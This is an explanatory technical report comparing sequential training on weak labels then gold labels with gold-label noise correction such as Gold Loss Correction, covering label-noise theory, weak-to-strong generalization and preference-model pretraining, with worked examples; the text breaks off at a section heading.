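# Training on weak labels and then gold labels, compared with using gold labels to correct the noise

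## Weak labels, gold labels and the ways to combine them

Supervised machine learning trains a model on labeled examples, such as a photograph labeled with the name of the animal in it or an email marked "spam". Correct labels are expensive because someone competent has to look at every example. Weakly supervised learning uses cheap labels that are often wrong, produced by keyword rules, non-experts or a smaller model. Developers who use weak labels often have a few trusted labels as well, and have to decide how to use them.

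Suppose a developer wants a classifier that decides whether a film review is positive or negative. A small language model has labeled 10,000 reviews with about 80% accuracy, so about 2,000 of its labels are wrong, and nobody knows which. Experts have labeled another 50 reviews without mistakes. The small model's labels are called weak labels, and the experts' are called gold labels (or clean, trusted or high-quality labels in some papers). The developer will use both to train a strong model, meaning a capable one, usually a large language model already trained on a lot of general text. With enough good labels, the strong model would classify reviews much better than the small model does.

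### Two kinds of label error

Different distributions of errors can produce the same 80% accuracy. With class-conditional noise, the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. For example, the small model might mislabel 10% of the 5,000 positive reviews and 30% of the 5,000 negative ones, making 500 and 1,500 errors, with every negative review equally likely to be mislabeled. A small table, called the corruption matrix in this report, describes such noise completely by giving the probability that an example of true class i receives weak label j.

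With instance-dependent noise, the chance of error depends on the review. For example, the small model might get 5% of 7,500 plainly written reviews wrong and 65% of 2,500 ironic ones, which again makes 2,000 errors. Irony is not one of the classes, so a single corruption matrix cannot show that the errors are concentrated in the ironic reviews. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the difference by making the matrix a function T(x) of the input x, with class-conditional noise as the special case in which T(x) is the same for every x.

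Most theory assumes the special case in which label errors depend only on an example's true class, but this does not hold for real labelers. Wei and colleagues paid crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes. A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time, and the errors depended on the image as well as its class. The errors of a small model that fails on hard cases also depend on the individual example.

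Even when label noise is class-conditional, its effect depends on which wrong labels it introduces. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a text classifier to pick one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. Replacing 20% of the training labels with random wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while replacing the same share with the option most easily confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the results show that the error rate alone is a poor guide to how much accuracy will fall.

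### The weak-to-strong setting

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI turned this old machine-learning problem into a question about AI oversight in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). People now steer AI models largely by judging their outputs, and if a model were much more capable than its judges, those judgments would be weak labels. The researchers could not test that case directly, so they used a small model in place of the human. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model (the student) on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. They measured the performance gap recovered, which is the student's gain over its supervisor divided by the ceiling's gain over the supervisor. If the small model scores 80% on film reviews, the student 88% and the ceiling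 96%, the student has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered roughly half the gap when supervised by a model of about GPT-2's level. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the figure was closer to a tenth. Their explanation for the gains is that the large model already has most of the relevant knowledge from pretraining, so the labels need only draw it out.

The student in that design never trains on a gold label. Mallen and Belrose (2024) objected in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* that a developer can usually afford some good labels, and that the practical problem is to combine a few of them with many bad ones.

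### Why a model can beat its labels and later copy their errors

A model can be more accurate than the labels it learns from because of how training updates it. After each batch of examples, training moves the model's predictions toward the labels. Under the usual loss, cross-entropy, the size of each example's contribution to the update depends on p − y, where p is the probability the model gives to a class and y is 1 if the label names that class and 0 if it does not.

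At the start, the strong model gives both classes a probability of about 0.5, so each of the 10,000 labels pushes it with a force of about 0.5. Suppose the errors are random. The 8,000 correct labels push the model toward features that reviews of one class share, such as words of praise, with a total force of 4,000. The 2,000 wrong labels push the other way with a force of 1,000, so the model learns the shared features. As it does, the correct labels lose force because p gets closer to y, and the wrong labels gain force. Once the model gives the true class a probability of 0.8, the two forces are equal at 1,600.

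A model that could use only shared features would settle there, with low confidence but still classifying every clearly written review correctly. A large network can also memorize wrong labels. It can use details peculiar to one review, such as an actor's name beside an odd turn of phrase, to fit that review's wrong label while keeping the general rule. These details can then distort its predictions on new reviews.

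Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, observed both phases in an image network after flipping 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class even for many images with a wrong label, but later it reproduced the wrong labels. They also proved that the same sequence occurs in a simple linear classifier with many input dimensions, so it is not specific to deep networks.

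Pretraining makes the early phase of training on weak labels more useful. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa on weak labels and tracked how well their predictions matched the weak and the true labels. A version with very little pretraining fitted the weak labels faster than the true ones. The standard version, pretrained on 100 billion words, matched the true labels better at first and only later moved toward the weak ones.

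A model can be much more accurate than the labels it was trained on. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a case close to the running example, in which three language models learned to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative with 20% of the training labels flipped at random. All three still reached about 91% accuracy, compared with 91% to 94% with clean labels. With 40% flipped, accuracy ranged from 58% to 85%. One of the models did better with 30% of its labels flipped than with none, which suggests that single results in such experiments depend a good deal on chance.

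Random flips are easier to handle than a small model's mistakes, which follow patterns that the strong model can learn. If the small model reads irony literally, the strong model can learn to do the same and repeat the error on new reviews. Burns and colleagues saw this happen. When the strong model was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then began to fall well before it had gone through the data once. It had not yet seen any example twice, so memorizing individual examples cannot fully explain the fall. They note that, with unlimited weak labels and enough training, the strong model should be expected to imitate its supervisor perfectly.

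The standard remedy is early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on held-out examples peaks. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that choosing this point with correct labels recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than choosing it with weak labels. The second difference is unsurprising, since a model scores higher on weak labels when it copies their errors. They called using correct labels this way cheating, because the labels came from the test set.

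Theory supports early stopping under some conditions. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyzed a simple network that learns from an even simpler one. When weak labels are plentiful, the student at some point in training predicts the true label for every training example, including the mislabeled ones. In their simulation, the supervisor was 85% accurate. A student with 20,000 weak labels became almost perfect, then lost most of that gain with more training. A student with 2,000 beat its supervisor even after fitting every weak label, so early stopping was not strictly necessary there. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which derives bounds on the student's error, also advises against excessive training.

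Two results from 2026 suggest that early stopping doesn't always help. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained image networks to tell cats from dogs, with randomly labelled pictures of cars making up a fifth of the training set. Small and shallow networks got worse as they fitted the random labels, but large, deep ones reached their best accuracy only after fitting all of them. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models learning modular arithmetic fitted the wrong labels before the right ones when every training step used the whole dataset. Both results concern artificially corrupted labels, and in the image experiments the random labels contained no pattern that could carry over to new pictures, whereas a small model's mistakes do contain one. For the film reviews, the stopping point probably still matters,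 but the weak labels are a poor way to find it.

### What fifty gold labels can pay for

That gives the developer one use for the gold labels, and there are several others:

- The developer can choose when to stop, by measuring accuracy on gold reviews at intervals and keeping the best version. Fifty reviews make a coarse gauge. If the true accuracy is 85%, the measurement has a standard error of about five points.
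- Gold labels can serve to estimate the noise. The small model labels the 50 reviews too, and the developer counts its mistakes in each class. Loss correction then builds the resulting corruption matrix into the training loss. With 25 reviews per class, an error rate of 20% comes with a standard error of eight points.
- Reweighting gives each weak example more or less influence on training, and gold reviews can help to set those weights.
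- Relabeling replaces doubtful weak labels with better guesses, which may come from a model that has learned from the gold ones.
- Finally, the developer can simply train the strong model on the 50 reviews.

Published comparisons have often counted only some of these uses of gold labels. A method may train only on weak labels, and so appear to need no gold ones, even though its developers use a large gold validation set to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. Zhu and colleagues examined this practice on eight language datasets. One of them, a set of IMDb film reviews, has 20,000 reviews with weak labels for training and 2,500 with gold labels for validation, so a developer using it is in a very different position from one who has only 50 gold labels.

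Zhu and colleagues tested five methods of learning from weak labels. All five beat the weak labels when the researchers used gold validation data to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When the validation labels were also weak, the methods that could still run barely improved on the weak labels, and did no better than with randomly chosen settings. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the full gold validation sets alone. In almost every case, it beat all the methods that had used the same gold labels only for validation.

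A fair comparison therefore needs a single gold budget, which is the total number of gold labels available, including those used for validation. Mallen and Belrose count both training and validation labels against the budget. A label used first to decide when to stop training and then as training data counts once, because the developer paid for it once. Labels used only to score the finished model don't count, provided that nobody changes the method after seeing the score.

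The rule affects some methods more than others. If the developer sets aside 20 of the 50 gold reviews to pick a stopping point, 30 remain for everything else. Training on gold labels alone can avoid setting any aside. Zhu and colleagues trained this way for a fixed 6,000 steps on every dataset, with no validation labels, and found that overfitting to the gold examples did no harm. Any method that uses the weak labels has to beat this gold-only baseline. Another simple option is plain mixing, which trains on both sets together without correcting the weak labels.

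Researchers and developers who have both kinds of label take one of three positions. Some favor sequential training, which trains the strong model on the 10,000 weak labels and then fine-tunes it on the 50 gold ones, so that training ends with correct labels. Others favor joint correction, which covers loss correction, reweighting and relabeling. They argue that gold labels help more by changing how thousands of weak labels are used in training than by serving as 50 more examples. A third group argues that a strong pretrained model needs so few good labels that the developer should train on the gold ones alone and, if 50 are too few, pay for more.

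## The case for weak labels first and gold labels second

In sequential training, the strong model first learns from the 10,000 weakly labeled film reviews that its task is to judge the writer's opinion of the film, regardless of the film's genre or the review's length. Training on the 50 gold reviews then only has to correct the mistakes the model picked up from the weak labels.

Fifty labels are very few for the first job. Llama-3 8B, an open language model from Meta, represents a text as lists of 4,096 numbers. A classifier that takes a weighted sum of one such list per review can fit almost any labeling of 50 reviews exactly, even a random one, so a perfect fit to the gold labels is poor evidence that the weights are right. The same classifier cannot fit most labelings of 10,000 reviews. If it agrees with 10,000 weak labels much more often than chance, it has found something that reviews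 of the same class share.

The second job is smaller. Suppose again that most of the small model's errors are on ironic reviews. After stage one, the strong model may classify plainly written reviews correctly but still get many ironic ones wrong. About 12 of the 50 gold reviews will be ironic. If the strong model already learned to recognize irony in pretraining, those 12 may be enough for it to learn that the literal reading is wrong.

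Sequential training doesn't need a noise model, so the developer never has to find out that irony was the problem. Loss correction needs an estimate of how the labels went wrong, and a bad estimate can do harm.

Like Burns and colleagues, Mallen and Belrose think that fine-tuning mostly draws out what a model learned in pretraining. They often found that a few dozen or a few hundred examples raised a model's accuracy on new, unrelated questions. Weak labels can therefore help a lot early in training. Once the model has nearly converged on the weak labels, more of them add little, and the next dollar is better spent on gold labels.

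### The procedure, step by step

Mallen and Belrose worked with yes-or-no language tasks. In most of their experiments, the strong model was Llama-3 8B and the weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which is about a sixteenth the size. They had fine-tuned the small model on 8,000 correct labels. Those labels don't count toward the gold budget, because the small model stands in for whatever cheap labeler a developer already has.

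Both stages use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, LoRA trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 17 million. This saves memory and limits how much a noisy first stage can overwrite what the model learned in pretraining. Mallen and Belrose caution that full fine-tuning might change some of their results.

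No example appears in both stages. If a gold review had appeared in stage one with a wrong label, the model might have memorized that label, and its score on the review would partly measure memory. With separate sets, every gold label also comes with a review that is new to the model.

Each stage holds back some of its labels for validation and measures performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive review a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on the score threshold that separates the classes. This is useful when the weak labels are biased toward one class, because the strong model can learn that bias and still rank the reviews well.

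The training program computes AUROC after every epoch (one pass through the training data) or every 50 steps, whichever comes sooner. It stops after four checks in a row that fail to beat the best score by at least 0.01, and then goes back to the version with the highest score. This form of early stopping has a weakness in each stage:

- In stage one the validation labels are weak as well, which makes them a poor guide to when to stop. The 0.01 threshold helps somewhat, since it ends training once agreement with the weak labels is only creeping upward.
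- In stage two the validation labels are gold but scarce. If the developer holds back 10 of the 50 reviews, five from each class, there are only 25 pairs of a positive and a negative review to compare, and AUROC can change only in steps of 0.04. Mallen and Belrose note that the method is a poor fit for sets of fewer than a dozen examples.

As a last precaution, Mallen and Belrose estimate Adam's running averages afresh in each stage. Adam, the optimizer that turns gradients into weight changes, keeps two of these averages for every trainable weight. The average of recent gradients sets the direction of the next step, and the average of their squares scales its size. At the end of stage one, both reflect the weak labels. With Adam's usual settings, the weak labels' effect on the first average would fade within a few dozen steps, but the second covers roughly the last 1,000. A stage lasts at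 most 625 steps in the main experiments, so without this reset the weak labels would still influence the step sizes throughout the gold stage.

New averages are unreliable because they rest on only a few batches of examples, and a large early step based on them could undo part of stage one. The learning rate therefore starts with a warmup, rising from near zero over the first 40 steps. If an epoch is shorter than 40 steps, the warmup lasts one epoch, since seeing the same examples again would not improve the averages. With 40 gold reviews for training and batches of 32, the warmup would last two steps.

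Mallen and Belrose chose the learning rates beforehand, using correct labels from two datasets. A developer who can reuse their settings saves gold labels.

### Three variants

The most successful variant puts two labeled examples in the prompt before each input, during both stages of fine-tuning. The examples are meant to specify the task, so that fine-tuning has less to change. Both carry weak labels, because Mallen and Belrose found that the quality of the examples in the prompt hardly mattered, although the quality of the fine-tuning labels mattered a great deal. Adding the examples raised accuracy by up to five percentage points at the same labeling cost, and this variant was the best choice at most budgets.

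In another variant, the experts label the examples that the model is least sure about after stage one. The developer runs the model on unlabeled examples and sends the experts those with a predicted probability closest to 0.5. This helped when the budget was just large enough to make some gold labels worth buying, but the experts cannot start work until stage one has finished. The method may also miss systematic errors in the weak labels. A model that has learned from them to read irony literally may be confident in its wrong answers, and the method would then skip the reviews that most need a gold label.

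The remaining variant uses a confidence loss from Burns and colleagues. During stage one, an extra loss term rewards the model for being confident in its own predictions, even where they differ from the weak labels. If the model is right more often than its labels, this should keep it from copying their mistakes. The term made little difference in these experiments, as in Burns and colleagues' tests with smaller models.

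Simply training on weak labels and then on gold labels may already capture most of the benefit. Zhu and colleagues found that the elaborate methods for learning from weak labels lost most of their advantage over ordinary fine-tuning once every method had a second stage of training on gold labels.

### A theorem about learning faster

Robinson, Jegelka and Sra (2020), in *Strength from Weakness*, proved that weak labels can reduce the number of gold labels needed to reach a given error. Their algorithm has two steps:

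1. Train a model on m weakly labeled examples and keep the features it has learned, written ĝ(x) for an input x.
2. Compute these features for n gold examples, and fit a new predictor f to the gold labels, using both x and ĝ(x).

The theorem bounds the excess risk, which is the expected loss of the finished model minus that of the best model of this two-part form. With gold labels alone, the usual guarantee is that excess risk falls as 1/√n. For the two-step algorithm, the bound is the sum of the error from fitting f, which falls about as 1/n, and the error from imperfect features, which depends on m. If the error on the weak task falls as 1/m^α and m grows like n^β, the total falls about as 1/n or 1/n^(αβ), whichever is slower. This holds when the weak labels are categories, such as "positive" and "negative".

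A common value for α is ½. In that case β has to be 2, meaning that m must grow like n², for the excess risk to fall about as 1/n. If the weak labels are continuous quantities, m has to grow like n⁴. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the categorical case works out as follows:

| Gold labels (n) | Gold labels alone (1/√n) | Weak labels needed (n²) | Weak labels, then gold (1/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
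| 100 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |

Using ten times as many gold labels improves the gold-only guarantee by a factor of about three. It improves the two-step guarantee by a factor of ten, but only if there are also a hundred times as many weak labels. With 10,000 weak reviews, the error from imperfect features remains at about 1/√10,000 = 0.01 however many gold labels there are, so the two-step guarantee would barely improve beyond a few hundred gold labels. With only 50, the developer is well within the range where the theorem favors using the weak labels.

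A simple case shows where the faster rate comes from. Suppose the features fully determine the true label, so the best predictor never errs. Then any predictor that gets even one gold example wrong can be ruled out. A predictor with error rate ε gets all n examples right with probability about e^(−εn), so predictors with error rates far above 1/n rarely remain. If even the best predictor is often wrong, no single example can rule out a predictor. It then takes on the order of 1/ε² examples to tell apart two predictors whose error rates differ by ε, which gives the slower 1/√n rate.

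The theorem covers problems that resemble the easy case, in the sense that they satisfy the central condition. This condition requires that, for some constant η > 0 and a best predictor f\*, the average of exp(−η(loss of f − loss of f\*)) is at most 1 for every predictor f. This means no other predictor can beat f\* by a wide margin on more than a small share of inputs.

### One representation for both tasks

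The theorem also assumes that a single set of features serves both tasks. A simple linear rule applied to these features must give the weak label, and the features together with the input must almost determine the true label. The algorithm has only the features it learned from the weak labels, not these ideal ones. Robinson and colleagues therefore also assume that if swapping one set of features for another matters little to the weak task, it matters little to the true one. This is strict for categorical labels, because if two sets of features lead to the same predicted weak label for a review, they must also lead to the same loss on its true label.

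The assumption can fail, for example, when the weak labels come from a small model that reads irony literally. Features that ignore irony are enough to reproduce those labels. Features that register irony are far more useful for predicting the true labels, but they reproduce the weak labels no better, so training on weak labels gives the model no reason to learn them. The guarantee is also less reassuring here, because it compares the finished model with the best one built on the features that suit the weak labels, and even that model may be poor if those features leave out irony. A pretrained strong model may avoid this problem because it already has features for irony before stage one, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

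The theorem also does not exactly cover Mallen and Belrose's procedure. In the theorem, the features stay fixed while a new predictor learns from the gold labels, whereas Mallen and Belrose keep training the same model.

Robinson and colleagues also tested their algorithm on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They trained a separate network to 90% accuracy and used its predictions as weak labels, so the errors depended on the image. With n gold labels alone, the final model's error fell roughly as n^−0.46. When the number of weak labels grew like n², it fell as n^−0.97, close to the predicted 1/n. With random errors at a similar rate, the exponents were −0.45 and −0.81, so the network's image-dependent errors were no worse than random ones in this experiment.

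The measured rates are less impressive than they look, because each increase in gold labels came with a much larger increase in weak ones. The theorem also cannot fully explain them. Its bound grows with the number of weights in the second predictor, and one layer of the predictor in these experiments has about two million, far too many for the bound to be informative about the error. Robinson and colleagues compared the algorithm only with training on gold labels alone. Neither the theorem nor the experiments show whether loss correction, reweighting or relabeling would make better use of the same labels.

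Another of their experiments suggests that sequential training has the advantage of working even when the weak labels aren't noisy versions of the gold ones. It used CIFAR-100, a similar dataset whose 100 classes fall into 20 broad groups. For example, "maple" and "oak" both belong to "trees". With the groups as weak labels and the classes as gold labels, error fell as n^−0.70, compared with n^−0.45 for gold labels alone.

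### Preference models trained on forum votes

AI developers have used this flexibility to train preference models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them. They use these scores as the reward when training the chatbot by reinforcement learning. The gold labels are people's judgments of which of two answers is better, and collecting them is expensive. Votes on public forums are a plentiful but less reliable substitute, since a popular answer isn't always a good one.

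In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried this and called it preference model pretraining. After ordinary pretraining, they trained language models on millions of comparisons from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, from Reddit and from Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism. They then fine-tuned the models on small sets of comparisons about summaries, sentence endings and ethical judgments. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the extra stage clearly improved models with more than about a billion parameters but did not help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the gain was smaller. The models improved even though forum votes often have little to do with the final tasks.

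The format of the forum data also mattered. A model trained on rankings learns a detailed order of answers, and Askell and colleagues suspected that it has to unlearn this order when the gold data call for a very different one. They replaced each comparison with two cruder judgments. The better text had to score higher with the tag "good" than with the tag "bad", and the worse text had to score higher with "bad". This raised accuracy after fine-tuning by about 5% with 500 pairs and 2% with 5,000, and an experiment with synthetic data supported their explanation. So a strong model can learn too much from weak labels, and some of the gold labels are then spent correcting that. Gold fine-tuning can also erase useful things the model learned from the weak labels.

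Anthropic used the method in its 2022 work on an actual assistant. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies train their models, Anthropic's researchers first trained all the project's preference models on forum and Wikipedia comparisons.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, ran a much larger version at Alibaba. They trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, then fine-tuned them on one of three sets of more carefully chosen comparisons. On a test of telling correct from incorrect solutions to math problems, training on the forum data first raised the largest model's accuracy from 69.9% to 77.2% when it was fine-tuned on about 7,000 comparisons, and from 79.4% to 83.0% when it was fine-tuned on 800,000. Accuracy in predicting which answers chatbot users prefer rose less, by about two points and one point.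 Some scores fell, mostly with the larger fine-tuning sets. In Alibaba's own reinforcement learning, adding the forum data raised the resulting chatbot's score on an internal coding test from 56.6 to 64.5.

The forum stage also gives a reason not to stop training on weak labels too soon. Early on, the model relied heavily on length, picking the preferred answer 82% of the time when it was the longer one but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. With more training, accuracy rose on pairs with a shorter winner and held steady on the rest. Wang and colleagues explain that the pairs with a shorter winner pushed the model to learn a better signal than length. Forum votes contain many such counterexamples to the length rule, but a small model that always reads irony literally would supply no labels that contradict its error.

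Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *CMI-RewardBench*, used the same order to train a model that judges generated music. They trained it first on 110,000 pairs labeled by an AI model and then on a few thousand expert judgments. Even these gold labels are open to dispute, since other annotators who judged 500 of the expert-labeled pairs again agreed with the original labels only about 75% of the time.

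Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Voice Aesthetic Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Listeners*, measured what each stage contributes. Their model describes how a voice sounds, for example warm or hesitant. The weak data were 30,000 recordings labeled by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the gold data were 1,500 recordings with about ten human votes each. The researchers scored the model's agreement with the majority of listeners using accuracy, which counts every recording equally, and macro-F1, which gives rare labels, such as an angry voice, as much weight as common ones.

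| Training | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | 58.9 | 43.5 |
| Human labels only | 68.3 | 38.1 |
| AI labels, then fine-tuning on human labels | 70.2 | 44.9 |
| AI labels, then reinforcement learning on human votes | 69.6 | 50.1 |

The model trained only on human labels was more accurate than the one trained only on AI labels but did worse on macro-F1, probably because 1,500 recordings contain few examples of the rare labels. Ordinary sequential fine-tuning beat both models on accuracy and macro-F1, though by less than two points over the better model on each measure. None of the runs mixed the two sets or used the human labels to correct Gemini's.

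The larger gain in macro-F1 came from using reinforcement learning in stage two. Jiang and colleagues rewarded the model for matching the full distribution of listeners' votes, including minority opinions. This worked only after training on the AI labels. Without that first stage, reinforcement learning on the human votes gave a macro-F1 of 34.7, lower than any run in the table.

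## The case for estimating the noise and correcting the loss

Loss correction is meant to keep the strong model from learning the weak labels' mistakes, whereas sequential training uses the gold labels to undo them afterward. For the film reviews, the corruption matrix has only two unknowns, the share of positive reviews that the small model labels negative and the share of negative reviews that it labels positive. Fifty gold reviews may be enough to estimate these two numbers even if they are too few to train a classifier.

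Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, turned this idea into a method called Gold Loss Correction (GLC).

### How the matrix changes the loss

Suppose the small model labels 80% of positive reviews and 60% of negative ones correctly. The corruption matrix C is then:

| True class | Weak label "positive" | Weak label "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.8 | 0.2 |
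| Negative | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The strong model reads a review and outputs s = (0.9, 0.1), a 90% probability that the review is positive. Ordinary training would compare this output with the weak label. Loss correction first turns it into a prediction of the weak label, by multiplying it by the transpose of C:

- Probability of the weak label "positive": 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76
- Probability of the weak label "negative": 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24

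The training program then computes the cross-entropy between (0.76, 0.24) and the weak label. If that label is "negative", the loss is −ln 0.24, or about 1.4, instead of −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. The label's push on the model falls even more, from 0.9 to 0.15. The push from a correct label also falls, but by a smaller factor, from 0.1 to 0.05. Without correction, the pushes from correct and wrong labels cancel out when the model gives the true class a probability of 0.8 on clearly positive reviews and 0.6 on clearly negative ones. With correction, they cancel out only when the model is certain of the true class, because the matrix turns (1, 0) into (0.8, 0.2), the actual mix of weak labels on positive reviews.

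Clear-cut reviews may not need the correction, since a probability of 0.6 is enough to classify them correctly. *A Non-Intrusive Correction Algorithm for Classification Problems with Corrupted Data* (Hou, Qin and colleagues, 2020) proved that if every input has one definite class and random labels replace fewer than half of the originals, a model trained on unlimited data classifies perfectly without correction.

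The correction matters more for ambiguous reviews. A review with a 30% chance of being positive receives the weak label "positive" with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52, so an uncorrected model classifies it as positive. The same happens to every review with a true probability of being positive between 25% and 50%. Correction moves the threshold back to 50%. It also matters when most examples of a class carry the same wrong label, since an uncorrected model will then learn the wrong class.

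### The algorithm

GLC trains two models, and only the second is for use:

1. Train a classifier on the weak labels alone, so that it learns to predict the weak label of a new example, mistakes included.
2. Run this classifier on the gold examples of class i and average the probabilities it gives to each label. The averages form row i of the estimated matrix Ĉ. Do the same for every class.
3. Train a new model on all the data. On weak examples, pass its output s through the transpose of Ĉ before computing the loss. On gold examples, use the ordinary loss.
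4. Discard the matrix. The new model's own output is the prediction of the true class.

The gold labels do two jobs here, filling the matrix and serving as training examples.

Step 2 should average the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its top choices. Suppose the first classifier has learned its task well and gives "positive" a probability of 0.8 on every positive review. Its top choice is then always "positive", so counting would give the row (1, 0), as if the weak labels on positive reviews contained no errors. Averaging gives the correct row, (0.8, 0.2).

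The first classifier should imitate the weak labels as closely as possible. If the small model labels ironic text as if it were literal, the first classifier must do the same, or the matrix will understate the error rate. Early stopping in step 1 could therefore do harm.

### Where the estimator comes from

Write y for the true class, ỹ for the weak label and x for the input. An entry of the matrix is Cᵢⱼ = p(ỹ = j | y = i). The derivation starts from two ways of writing the probability of seeing a particular input and weak label together, given the true class:

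p(ỹ | y, x) · p(x | y) = p(ỹ | y) · p(x | ỹ, y)

When both sides are summed over all inputs x, p(x | ỹ, y) on the right sums to 1, which leaves p(ỹ | y), the quantity to be estimated. The left side becomes the average of p(ỹ | y, x) over inputs of class y. So Cᵢⱼ is the probability, averaged over examples of class i, that an example receives the weak label j.

That probability still depends on y, which the first classifier never sees. GLC therefore assumes that ỹ and y are conditionally independent given x, so that p(ỹ | y, x) = p(ỹ | x). In words, once the text of a review is known, its true class gives no further information about which weak label it will get. The classifier from step 1 estimates p(ỹ | x), written p̂(ỹ | x), and the nᵢ gold examples of class i stand in for the whole class:

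Ĉᵢⱼ = (1/nᵢ) × the sum of p̂(ỹ = j | x) over the gold examples x of class i

The assumption is reasonable for a small model that is given only the review and not the right answer. Hendrycks and colleagues also prove that it holds whenever the input fully determines the class. They needed this proof for most of their own experiments, in which a program made the errors by looking up the true label and changing it.

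Step 3 requires a different assumption, that the noise is class-conditional. Only then does one matrix correctly convert a prediction of the true class into a prediction of the weak label for every input. If a review could belong to either class, class-conditional noise makes its weak label depend on its true class, which conditional independence rules out. Both assumptions can therefore hold for an informative matrix only if the text determines the class. When many gold reviews are ambiguous, the averaging in step 2 blends the rows of the matrix and makes the weak labels look less informative than they are.

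### Why a few gold labels can be enough

With K classes, the matrix has K² entries, but each row sums to 1, so only K(K − 1) are free. That is two for the film reviews and 90 for a ten-class problem, far fewer parameters than even LoRA trains.

Hedderich, Zhu and Klakow (2021), in *Analysing the Noise Model Error for Realistic Noisy Label Data*, worked out how precisely a developer can estimate each entry by counting the weak labeler's mistakes on gold examples. If the true value of an entry is M and there are n gold examples of that class, the variance of the estimate is M(1 − M)/n. This is largest at M = 0.5, so the standard error is never more than 0.5/√n:

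| Gold examples of the class (n) | Largest standard error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.05 |

The main attraction of the method is that these figures don't depend on the size of the strong model or the difficulty of the task. GLC's averages have no more sampling error than counts do, but they add the first classifier's error, which more gold labels can't reduce. *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation* (Kye, Choi and colleagues, 2021) separates these two errors in a bound, one part of which shrinks as the weak dataset grows, while the other shrinks exponentially with the number of gold examples per class.

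How the developer picks the gold examples also matters. Hedderich and colleagues compared labeling a random sample with collecting the same number of examples from each class. In one dataset of names in Estonian news text, only about 6,000 of more than 200,000 words refer to places. Random sampling found so few examples of the rare classes that the matrix had roughly three times as much error as with equal numbers per class. Equal numbers also gave more accurate models.

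In the same experiments, the higher the expected error of the matrix, the worse the finished model performed, with a correlation of −0.96 or stronger. The relationship held when the number of gold training examples was fixed and only the number used for the matrix changed, so it isn't just an effect of extra training data. Correcting for noise helped in most cases, but with very few gold labels it sometimes made the model worse.

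### When the matrix is nearly singular

Whether a standard error of 0.16 is tolerable depends on the matrix. For two classes, let a be the share of positive reviews with a wrong label and b the share of negative ones. If a review is positive with probability p, its weak label is "positive" with probability w = b + (1 − a − b)p. Solving for p gives

p = (w − b) / (1 − a − b)

The denominator is the determinant of C. In the example above it is 1 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.4, so an error of 0.05 in w becomes an error of 0.125 in p. If both error rates are 45%, the determinant is 0.1 and the same error becomes 0.5, which is enough to move a prediction from near certainty to about 50%. When the determinant is zero, the matrix is singular. Both classes then receive the same mix of weak labels, so no method can learn to distinguish them using those labels alone. Hou and colleagues apply the inverse of the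 matrix to the output of a trained model, so they have to exclude singular matrices explicitly. GLC never computes an inverse, but its loss has the same solution and is just as sensitive to errors in w.

*Beyond Images* (2022) illustrates this with equal error rates in both classes. Misjudging the rate by 10 percentage points does little damage when the true rate is 10%. But when the true rate is 40%, the estimate may be 50%, which makes every entry of the noise matrix 0.5. The corrected prediction is then (0.5, 0.5) whatever the strong model outputs, so the model learns nothing from the weak labels.

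This is a danger when the gold budget is small. Suppose the small model mislabels 40% of each class and the developer counts its errors on ten gold reviews per class. There is about a 12% chance that exactly ten of the 20 weak labels are wrong, which makes the estimated matrix singular. There is a further 13% chance that more than ten are wrong, which makes the estimated determinant negative, and the strong model then learns from the weak labels to call positive reviews negative. With a 20% error rate, the combined chance of these outcomes is about 0.3%. A handful of gold labels can therefore be enough when the weak labels are fairly good, but many more are needed when the weak labels are very noisy.

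### What GLC achieved on artificial noise

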